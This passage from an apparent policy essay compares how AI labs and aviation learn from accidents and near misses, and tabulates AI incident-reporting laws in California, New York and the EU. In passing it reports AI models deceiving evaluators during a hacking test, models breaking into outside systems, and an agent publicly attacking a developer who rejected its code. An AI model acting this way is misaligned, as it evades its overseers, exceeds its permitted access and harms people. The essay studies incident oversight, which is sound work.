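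These differences suggest that labs will learn faster than platforms from small, repeated failures that they can reproduce. Labs are likely to do worse with dangers that cause no early accidents, or whose first accident is also the worst.

### How aviation learns from accidents

Aviation has an alternative to waiting for public outcry. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It is independent of the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules. International standards say that crash investigations should aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to adopt them.

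The industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

Two years later, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. NASA was a good choice because it could not punish pilots. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. People have since filed more than two million reports.

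American airlines had no major fatal crash from February 2009 to January 2025, while carrying hundreds of millions of passengers a year. But aircraft, warning systems and pilot training also improved, and no country adopted the new technology but went without investigations, so nobody can say how much the reporting contributed.

Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that data collected before the crash showed more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport.

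AI companies have begun to copy parts of this. OpenAI published a technical report on the September incident within five days, so other labs could check their own systems for the same weakness, which other airlines could not do in 1974. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into outside systems. This is probably the best argument for sharing such reports, because one company's disclosure led another to discover a problem it had missed.

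OpenAI also lets any employee flag a suspected incident. It promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. But OpenAI still investigates itself. An employee who wants to publish a case and is overruled can appeal only to senior leadership, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline.

Models may also be harder to learn from than aircraft. An airline can fly the same type of plane for decades, so a lesson stays useful, but labs replace their models within months. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants to make structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, as the aviation and nuclear industries do for their systems. It concedes that matching their rigour is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

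### What labs must report

Three laws now require or will soon require AI companies to report serious incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

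SB 53, New York's law and the EU's rules all set a high threshold for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, a company must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law covers much the same incidents. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

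The September incident hurt nobody and probably fell below all of these thresholds. California's rule may have applied to the July breach, because OpenAI's models deceived their evaluators during a test of hacking skills that was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's voluntary procedure is broader than the law here, because it covers incidents that caused no injury. But the company can withdraw it, as platforms have withdrawn other voluntary measures.

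Thresholds based on harm tend to miss the incidents that matter most as warnings. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its proposed criteria on ten past incidents. An incident in which an AI agent researched and publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its code rated only an "alert". Signs of mental health crises among ChatGPT users rated "escalate", partly because the problem appeared at several companies. That ranking is reasonable if the aim is to deal with present suffering, but an agency looking for early signs of uncontrolled AI would want to know much more about the agent incident.

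Definitions of an AI incident can exclude near misses. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two databases of AI incidents. One includes events that nearly caused harm, while the other counts an event only once it "becomes public", which would leave out most of what happens inside a lab.

The public will learn little from the state laws at first. California's SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential, which may encourage companies to be frank. The state's emergency services office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Anthropic.

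None of the three laws creates an independent body to investigate AI accidents, or protects a company or engineer from penalties in return for reporting a near miss. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something closer to aviation's system. Companies would decide in advance what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency, which would have extensive access to the AI system to find out what went wrong. But the agency would also contain the incident and strengthen defences afterwards, whereas aviation separates investigators from rule-makers, partly because people tell investigators more when those investigators cannot punish them.
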